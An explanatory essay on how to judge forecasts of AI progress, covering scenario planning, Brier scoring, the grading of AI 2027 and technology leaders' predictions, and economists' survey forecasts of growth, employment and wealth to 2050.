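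Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. The economist Bryan Caplan summarizes the results in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*. Tetlock asked the experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up, and gave them a similar task about the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, which made them less accurate. Specialists whom Tetlock called "foxes" were affected most. Foxes draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and usually forecast better than other experts, but here their openness to new possibilities seems to have made their forecasts worse.

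Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it would not correct the distortion, because the estimates for the most vivid possibilities had probably grown the most. A better approach is to write several contrasting stories in about the same detail, including one in which little changes, and to make their probabilities add up to 100% from the start. Contrasting stories keep people from focusing on a single future, though Tetlock's results suggest that on their own they can make every future seem likely.

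A later randomized experiment supports this reading. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, including Tetlock, gave some volunteers about 45 minutes of training in scenarios (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The training encouraged them to imagine more possibilities, but it also warned them against probabilities that add up to more than 100% and against overpredicting change. A second group learned to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, and a third had no training. Over the following months, all three groups forecast real events, such as whether the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

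Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Scenario training improved accuracy and probability training improved it more, but both gains were modest. Among people working alone, average scores in a question's first week were 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about scenarios for 2040. It does suggest that imagining futures can help when people also learn to keep their probabilities consistent.

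### Signposts

The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios can overlap, that the real future will include elements of each, and that one may turn into another. This is sensible advice for planners, but it means that almost nothing that happens by 2030 could show the scenarios to be wrong. People who work with scenarios often reply that they never meant them as predictions. That answers the charge of error, but a minister still can't use a set of scenarios that fits almost any outcome to work out which one is coming.

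Scoblic and Tetlock proposed using signposts to connect scenarios to forecasts. For each scenario, planners write questions about the next year or two whose answers would differ if that future were on its way. Each question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. A question about a published statistic on a named date meets this standard, but "Will AI transform work?" is too vague. The questions cover the near future because even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away.

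A planner might use the method to tell Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy. Suppose she starts by thinking them equally likely and ignores the other scenarios. Her signpost is a fall of at least a third in British advertisements for entry-level office jobs between 2026 and 2028. She gives this a 60% chance if Transformation Economy is coming and 15% if Augmented Growth is. If the fall happens, the chance of Transformation Economy rises from 50% to 80%:

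(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.80

If it doesn't happen, the chance drops to 32%. She would learn nothing from a signpost that was 60% likely in both scenarios. A signpost also has to come early enough to act on. In Transformation Economy the big job losses begin in 2029, so a signpost based on unemployment itself would leave hardly any time to prepare.

A recent example of this approach is *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus. Experts on a subject first identify the forces that are most important and most uncertain, and forecasters then put probabilities on questions based on those forces. Its developers have tried it on the question of how AI will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. Signposts can still fail, because planners may choose the wrong ones or misjudge how closely they follow the scenario.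 There is also no proven alternative to scenario planning for the rarest events. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Paul Goodwin and George Wright reviewed expert judgment, statistical models and prediction markets, found basic weaknesses in all of them, and judged scenario planning problematic too.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The two most widely read AI scenarios of recent years come from the AI Futures Project, a small US nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The scenarios look similar but have different purposes, and readers who miss this tend to criticize each for the wrong thing.

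*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems are far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy. They worked forward one period at a time, threw out the first complete version and started again, drawing on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the ending they wrote first, the race between companies and countries continues and humanity does not survive. They then added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises, in which developers slow down.

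Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, to arrive in 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. To see how both can be true, suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 48% spread thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 28%, and the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. The authors had a range of dates in mind, but a story can follow only one timeline, and readers remembered that one.

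The scenario reached a far larger audience than most forecasts do. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, recommended it while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. Its concrete dates and numbers were part of its appeal, and they have let people grade its early predictions against events.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues described what they think governments should do, calling it "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China act together to delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write the earlier scenario, called the new one a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

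Critics have objected to it for different reasons. Semafor reported that people who want faster AI development dismissed the fear behind it. Faster, Please!, the newsletter of the economic policy writer James Pethokoukis, argued that one absurd premise is reason enough to dismiss an entire scenario. That objection is fair only to the parts of a scenario that depend on the premise. A commenter on the announcement asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are and how drastic American politics can be.

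Friedman makes the most serious objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He reports that *AI 2040* presents a plan its authors individually give only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, with about a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or is badly weakened within ten years. Low odds alone don't count against a recommendation, since a plan with a 10% chance may still be worth attempting. Friedman's complaint is that *AI 2040* claims to test a policy but assumes the political change the policy depends on. A proper test would also include bad cases, such as one in which the United States slows its own companies and the agreement with China then collapses.

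The same problem affects what the scenario implies for ordinary people. In a footnote that another commenter quoted, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, and the average person's real wealth grows by a similar factor, partly thanks to a "Citizen's Dividend". But the average would rise about as much if a few owners kept nearly all the gain. A typical household's gain depends on the dividend, which the scenario includes as a policy recommendation.

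## How good are forecasts by AI researchers and technology leaders?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered *AI 2040* as a recommendation, so events can't prove it wrong. But they have made forecasts with dates elsewhere, as have many other researchers and most heads of AI companies, and enough of those dates have passed for a rough assessment. Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting what AI systems would be able to do a year later, but worse at predicting when AI would reach larger milestones and how the rest of society would respond.

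### Scoring a forecast

Grading a forecast requires a resolution rule, agreed in advance, that defines what counts as the event happening. "AI will write 90% of code" has no such rule. A grader would have to decide whose code counts, whether to measure lines written or lines kept, and whether a line written by AI still counts after a person edits it. A forecaster who settles these questions afterwards will be tempted to choose answers that make the forecast look right.

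Once there is a rule and a probability, the Brier score from the previous section measures the error. For events that either happen or don't, forecasters often use a simpler version that counts only the gap for the event itself and so gives half the earlier figure. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

If an event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.9² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards people for stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

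A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives all ten a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help us tell which five to expect. A second forecaster gives five of the events a 90% chance, and four of them happen. She gives the other five a 10% chance, and one happens. She is overconfident, since 80% and 20% would have matched the results, but her average squared error (the Brier score, where lower is better) is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the first forecaster.

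Most public claims about AI come without a probability, so graders can only mark them right or wrong. This favors cautious forecasters, who can score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

### The record before modern AI

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level, drawn from a database of 257 predictions about AI. Over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those in earlier predictions that had already failed. If forecasters in different decades all expect AI in about twenty years, their dates probably reflect little evidence about AI. Forecasters today have years of measurements of AI performance, so the old failures are only a weak reason to dismiss current forecasts.

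Critics also accuse forecasters of choosing dates that suit their own hopes. In 1993 the MIT researcher Pattie Maes listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. The dates matched closely, as if each colleague expected the technology just in time to escape death. Writers later called this pattern the Maes-Garreau law. The evidence for it is weak, because Maes's list was informal and Armstrong and Sotala found predicted dates scattered widely before and after the forecasters' expected deaths.

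### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI, provides a better test. It asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the 421 responses. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2030. If enthusiasm leads people to overestimate progress, this group should have overestimated it.

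| Question | Level in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
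| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first four rows are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. These forecasts were mostly close, and the largest error was an underestimate. OpenAI's o3 model surpassed two of the starting levels soon after the survey opened, so the forecasters had a smaller improvement to predict than the table suggests.

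They did worse on revenue and public opinion. They predicted about half the actual revenue and roughly three times the actual level of public concern. Epoch AI found that the revenue figure for 2024 was too low, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The two errors went in opposite directions, so no simple rule, such as discounting what AI enthusiasts say, would have fixed both.

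Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

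People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted AI progress a year ahead about as accurately as people who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree about how AI systems will score on tests next year but disagree about whether those tests measure what it takes to replace a worker. Accuracy a year ahead therefore does little to show whose forecasts for 2035 are better.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has a longer record. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which the team grades in the following edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the team counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The predictions don't include probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the team got many long shots right or missed many predictions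 it was sure of. The team also grades its own predictions, though it publishes a reason for every verdict.

Many of its misses were right about direction but wrong about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked this prediction as a miss a year later, but it later came true. The forecast would have misled a company planning its 2024 budget but been useful to a government planning for the next decade.

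### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. At that pace, something due 20 months after publication would take about 31 months.

The predictions behind the overall grade varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, the authors calculated the overall grade by averaging within each category before combining the categories. A plain average of all fifteen would have been 75%. They judged most of their descriptions of events to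 be on pace, including one of AI agents that impress in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice. However, they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real lead was closer to zero to two months.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The authors had also been changing their own dates. Their main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The table shows the date by which each author gave it a 50% chance of arriving.

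| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible. Even under that assumption, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in AI's ability to complete long programming tasks. Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself, but if a forecaster's dates always move in the same direction, readers can predict the next revision, and the forecaster should already have made it. Kokotajlo and his coauthors moved their dates later during 2025 and then moved them earlier in 2026, as one would hope of people who respond to evidence. But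 Kokotajlo's date moved by about two years in eight months, so nobody should have made plans that depended on the first one.

A simple model in the August update shows why such dates move so easily. It starts from "uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2 times. He thought the amount above 1 was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20 times:

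Months needed = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

That gives a date of May 2028. The date moves to November 2027 with a doubling time of 3.5 months, or to May 2029 with a starting uplift of only 1.2 times. Both assumptions are defensible. In April 2026 Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 times, whereas a study that measured programmers' work found between 1.04 and 1.2 times. The researchers thought their result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

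### A surprise at Anthropic

That study came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR's staff also worked inside Anthropic, where they studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

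Most of the published support comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors.

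Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's report to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their models, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. If the estimate is right, a 4% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible.

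One such surprise should reduce confidence in a model considerably. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model was sound and thought that, if it wasn't, the chance of such a speedup was 30%. After the speedup, her confidence in the model falls to about 35%:

(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.35

The speedup is an estimate, however. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of only about 1.3.

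All the forecasters thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

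Several simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Another method kept only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate, and gave February 2027. That date deserves less weight because it relies on the few runs that fit and assumes their forecasts are also right. Lifland and colleagues called their search for the model's mistakes highly preliminary. They had good reason to move their dates earlier, since AI that is already speeding up research should bring the milestone closer. But their largest single source was METR's report, which covers one company and leaves a wide range of speeds possible.

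### What technology leaders actually said

Summaries of leaders' predictions often leave out the hedges. The best-known claim about jobs comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported in May that he had said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That is the reporters' paraphrase. In the direct quote, Amodei imagines a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs", which Axios describes as one very possible scenario.

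Two months earlier, Amodei had forecast AI capabilities in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve. He was also 70 or 80 percent confident that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two, three or maybe four years. The table lists these forecasts alongside well-known claims by other leaders.

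| Who and when | Claim | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" next year | End of 2020 | Miss |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Miss |
| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that works as "a sort of mid-level engineer", probably in 2025 | End of 2025 | Too vague to grade |
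| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Miss on timing |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | In 2026, systems that can "figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Hit |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Nobel-level models, 70–80% confidence | March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2030 | Not yet due |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | AI as capable as people by 2030, about 50% | End of 2030 | Not yet due |

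Musk's robotaxi claim is the easiest to grade, because Tesla had no driverless taxis at the end of 2020. Whether his second claim was right depends on what "smarter" means, since AI already surpassed most people at many kinds of mental work by April 2026. But he was defining artificial general intelligence, and in November the AI Futures forecasters still expected AI that beats top experts at virtually every task to arrive later.

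Amodei was right that AI would take over more coding, and it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But across software in general, the change has been slower than he forecast. Even at Google, AI generated only about half of new code in 2026, according to its parent company, Alphabet. The forecast that Altman, who heads OpenAI, made in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* was correct on any reasonable reading, because AI has solved long-open mathematical problems.

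Amodei (2024) had also written in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. No outcome could prove this wrong, so it doesn't belong in a list of graded forecasts. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave a probability of 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Amodei took more of a risk by giving his Nobel-level forecast a 75% probability, which would score about 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

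These claims are a poor sample of what leaders believe, because journalists repeat bold statements more often than cautious ones and nobody keeps a complete list. But in each miss, the leader expected a change sooner than it came.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Leaders of AI companies can see unreleased models and unpublished experimental results. Amodei has also made an important forecast that has largely proved correct. By his account, he and some colleagues at OpenAI concluded in 2019 and 2020 that models would keep improving with more data and computing power, even as the cost of training rose from thousands of dollars to billions.

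Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the expectations of AI company insiders as modest evidence. If nobody at these companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some insiders do expect it should count as some evidence for it. But people who believe AI will soon transform the world are more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies, so agreement among staff partly reflects who chose to work there.

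Insiders can also misjudge how AI is affecting their own work. In a randomized trial with AI tools from early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people's estimates of their own productivity remain uncertain. METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers, whose median answers were that AI tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR was cautious about even the lower figures.

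Technology leaders' financial interests are hard to interpret because both optimistic and alarming forecasts can benefit their companies. Hamel and Zanini (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, argue that confident predictions about AI provided the rationale for a boom in capital spending. Companies that depend on this money benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Warnings that AI will replace junior office workers can also help these companies by leading employers to expect savings on wages. Amodei gave his warning to Axios after a day on stage promoting his company's models.

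But alarm can also hurt these companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI companies were in "full panic" over public dislike of AI and of data centers. Amodei suggested taxing AI companies' revenue and pointed out that this was against his own economic interest. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that he urged the industry to slow its progress in September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone could find a selfish motive for the promises, the warnings and even the proposed tax, which might make the company look responsible. Since a selfish motive can be found for any statement, finding one doesn't help a reader decide whether the statement is true.

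Disagreement within the company is more informative. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had written that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far. He did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. This doesn't contradict Amodei's claim, which runs until 2030, but it shows that not everyone at Anthropic with access to inside information expects large job losses soon.

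### The expectations gap

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, August 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the responding staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

A survey covered 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). On average, Anthropic employees expected AI to be able to do the work that fills 75% of their working hours by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

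Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in the two groups. Like the two economists in the first section, the groups disagreed about AI's progress rather than about how that progress would affect jobs. If Anthropic's staff came to share the public's view of AI's future abilities, their unemployment forecasts would probably move towards the public's.

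Part of the gap may come from experience at work. 26% of US adults who use AI in their jobs said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's employees. Software work suits AI unusually well, so we can't tell from the survey whether these employees are seeing early what will later happen elsewhere or generalizing from an exceptional workplace.

The researchers also entered each person's answers into an economic model and calculated the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about how much time AI saves explained more of the difference than any other factor. The model produced these figures, and many respondents might reject them if asked directly about growth. The two groups agree about how AI affects jobs, but they could both be wrong, because neither has seen AI do most of the work in an economy.

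### From test scores to jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but nine years later American hospitals were still short of radiologists. The work includes much more than reading images, and demand for scans had grown. Hinton knew as much about the technology as anyone, but forecasting radiologists' jobs also required knowledge of hospitals.

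The State of AI Report shows a similar difference across topics. With half credit for partial hits, its predictions up to 2024 about companies' products and behavior scored 75%, and those about research scored 63%. The six predictions about policy also did well, at 67%, but those about investment and geopolitics each scored 38%. Those last two categories had only four predictions each, so turning one miss into a hit would have raised a category's score by 25 percentage points.

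Businesses can struggle to predict even their own behavior. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares how much AI American firms expected to use with how much they later used. It finds that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their expectations. Firms seem to have learned by answering repeated surveys about something they could soon observe. People who forecast mass unemployment from AI can't learn this way, because it has never happened.

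Even a perfect forecast of AI models would not tell us how they will affect jobs. A bank that could automate its clerks' work might not do so, because the disruption might outweigh the savings, regulators might forbid it, or the bank might prefer to have the clerks serve more customers. If the bank does dismiss them, they may find other work quickly or slowly. A forecast about jobs therefore requires knowledge of both AI and the labor market. AI researchers have no special knowledge of most of these questions, and labor economists may understand them well but misjudge how quickly the technology is changing.

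### Testing Amodei's forecast

Five questions are enough to test most forecasts about AI:

1. What published result, by what date, would show that the forecast was wrong?
2. How likely does the forecaster think it is?
3. How accurate have earlier forecasts of the same kind been?
4. What would the forecaster gain if people believed it?
5. What has to happen between now and the predicted outcome, and how much of it has happened?

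Amodei's unemployment claim is only moderately easy to check. Unemployment is an official statistic, and the period he named ends in May 2030, but Axios does not report whether one month above 10% would count. A grader would also need a way to tell whether AI was the cause, since the US rate reached 14.8% in April 2020 because of the pandemic. The claim about half of entry-level white-collar jobs is harder to check because no official statistic defines such jobs.

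He said "could" without giving a probability. That might mean 10% or 60%, and a government would prepare very differently for each. On the third question, his early view of how models would improve was right. He was also right about the direction of change in coding, but he expected it too soon. Neither forecast is much evidence of his skill at predicting unemployment, on which he has no record. The fourth question is inconclusive because his interests could bias his forecast in either direction.

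The fifth forecast is the one there is most reason to doubt at present. In June 2026 unemployment was 4.2%. In a labor force of about 170 million people, reaching 10% would mean roughly 10 million more unemployed, or about 210,000 more every month until May 2030. Fortune reports that McCrory looked for early signs of this in official data and found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Anthropic's AI than among other workers. This is evidence that the rise had not begun by mid-2026, but it is little help in judging whether one could begin in 2028 with much better AI.

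The claim is therefore weak as a prediction but useful as a warning, because AI has improved quickly enough to make such a rise in unemployment possible and governments need years to prepare for one. Amodei could make it much more useful by giving the probability that unemployment will average more than 10% in at least one calendar year before 2030. A forecast of 30% would get a Brier score of 0.09 if that never happened and 0.49 if it did.

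## What do economists and other forecasters expect for growth, work and wealth?

Amodei gave no probability for his warning about unemployment, and neither have most people who disagree with him. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups for numerical forecasts, from how capable AI will be in 2030 to how it will affect growth, work and wealth by 2050. Most respondents expected AI to improve a great deal and the economy to change fairly little.

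### The survey

The sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy (the "AI experts"), 401 members of the US public and 38 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate probabilistic forecasts. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took about eight hours each. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents.

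Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes good literature reviews, rarely solves hard problems | Can do half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly |
| Moderate | Runs laboratories with human assistants and improves existing technology | Can do almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Do the same in any US home, as fast as people |
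| Rapid | Finishes years of research in days, weeks or months | Outperforms every freelance engineer | Work in any home and do the full range of factory jobs |

In the rapid scenario, AI can also run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. An ability counts only if AI costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would use it.

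On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario an average of 13%, AI experts 16% and the public 18%. The question asked how likely a panel of experts in 2030 would be to pick each scenario as the best match, so a world that fell somewhat short of the rapid description could still count as rapid. Answers to this kind of question are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of a separate expert panel, needed a correction after readers found such an error.

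Respondents then forecast each economic outcome overall, given everything they believed, and again assuming each scenario came true. For the main outcomes, they also gave a range for the overall forecast and another for the rapid scenario, each with a 10% chance that the true figure would fall below it and a 10% chance that it would fall above it.

### Fast AI, ordinary growth

The table shows the economists' median forecasts. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces. The growth figures are averages over the five years before each date, adjusted for inflation. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

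| Outcome | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The overall growth forecast looks unremarkable, but most official and private forecasters expect only about 2% a year to 2030. Economists who thought AI would add little to growth mentioned shortages of power and chips, an aging population, trade wars and how long factories took to reorganize around electric motors.

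Even the forecasts for the rapid scenario have precedents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that the richest tenth last held 80% of US wealth in 1939, and that labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

The study attributes about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 in the rapid scenario. This estimate applies the 4.2-point gap in labor force participation between the slow and rapid scenarios to today's adult population. It doesn't show why people would leave the labor force. Some might retire early on stock market gains, and others might give up looking for work. Economists forecast only 6% unemployment in the rapid scenario, but that figure excludes people who have given up looking.

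Median household income, the income of a household in the middle of the distribution, may be the most informative forecast for people who live on wages. Economists expected it to rise, after inflation, from $80,610 in 2023 to about $93,000 in 2050 overall, or $100,000 in the rapid scenario. Under these forecasts, rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger than in the overall forecast but raise the middle household's income by only 7%. By the tests in the first section, that household would be better off than today and better off than with slow AI, but its share of total income would shrink. In the rapid scenario, AI experts expected faster growth than economists did (5.3% a year by 2050) but a lower median income ($95,000).

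Individual forecasts vary widely around these medians. The next table shows economists' forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario. The middle column gives the range covering the central half of their best guesses, and the last column gives the range from the median low figure to the median high figure.

| Outcome | Median | Central half of best guesses | Typical low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 3.5% | 3.0% to 4.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
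| Labor force participation | 55.0% | 50% to 60% | 45.5% to 61% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth | 80.0% | 74% to 82% | 70% to 85% |

The economists' forecasts, pooled by Karger and colleagues, imply a roughly one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in this scenario. The 55% median also depends on the extra weight given to experienced and North American economists, without which it would be 58%.

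### Retraining or guaranteed jobs

The researchers also described six policies and asked whether the United States should adopt each one and how it would affect the economy. The last column gives economists' median forecast of each policy's effect, in percentage points, on labor force participation in 2030 in the rapid scenario.

| Policy | Economists in favor | Public in favor | Effect on participation |
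|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with up to $25,000 a year for courses | 71.8% | 78.5% | +1 |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of past salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 |
| Federal AI program costing 0.4% of GDP a year | 55.8% | 44.6% | 0 |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 |
| Tax on electricity for large AI operations, paid out to consumers | 30.5% | 55.2% | 0 |
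| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | +2 |

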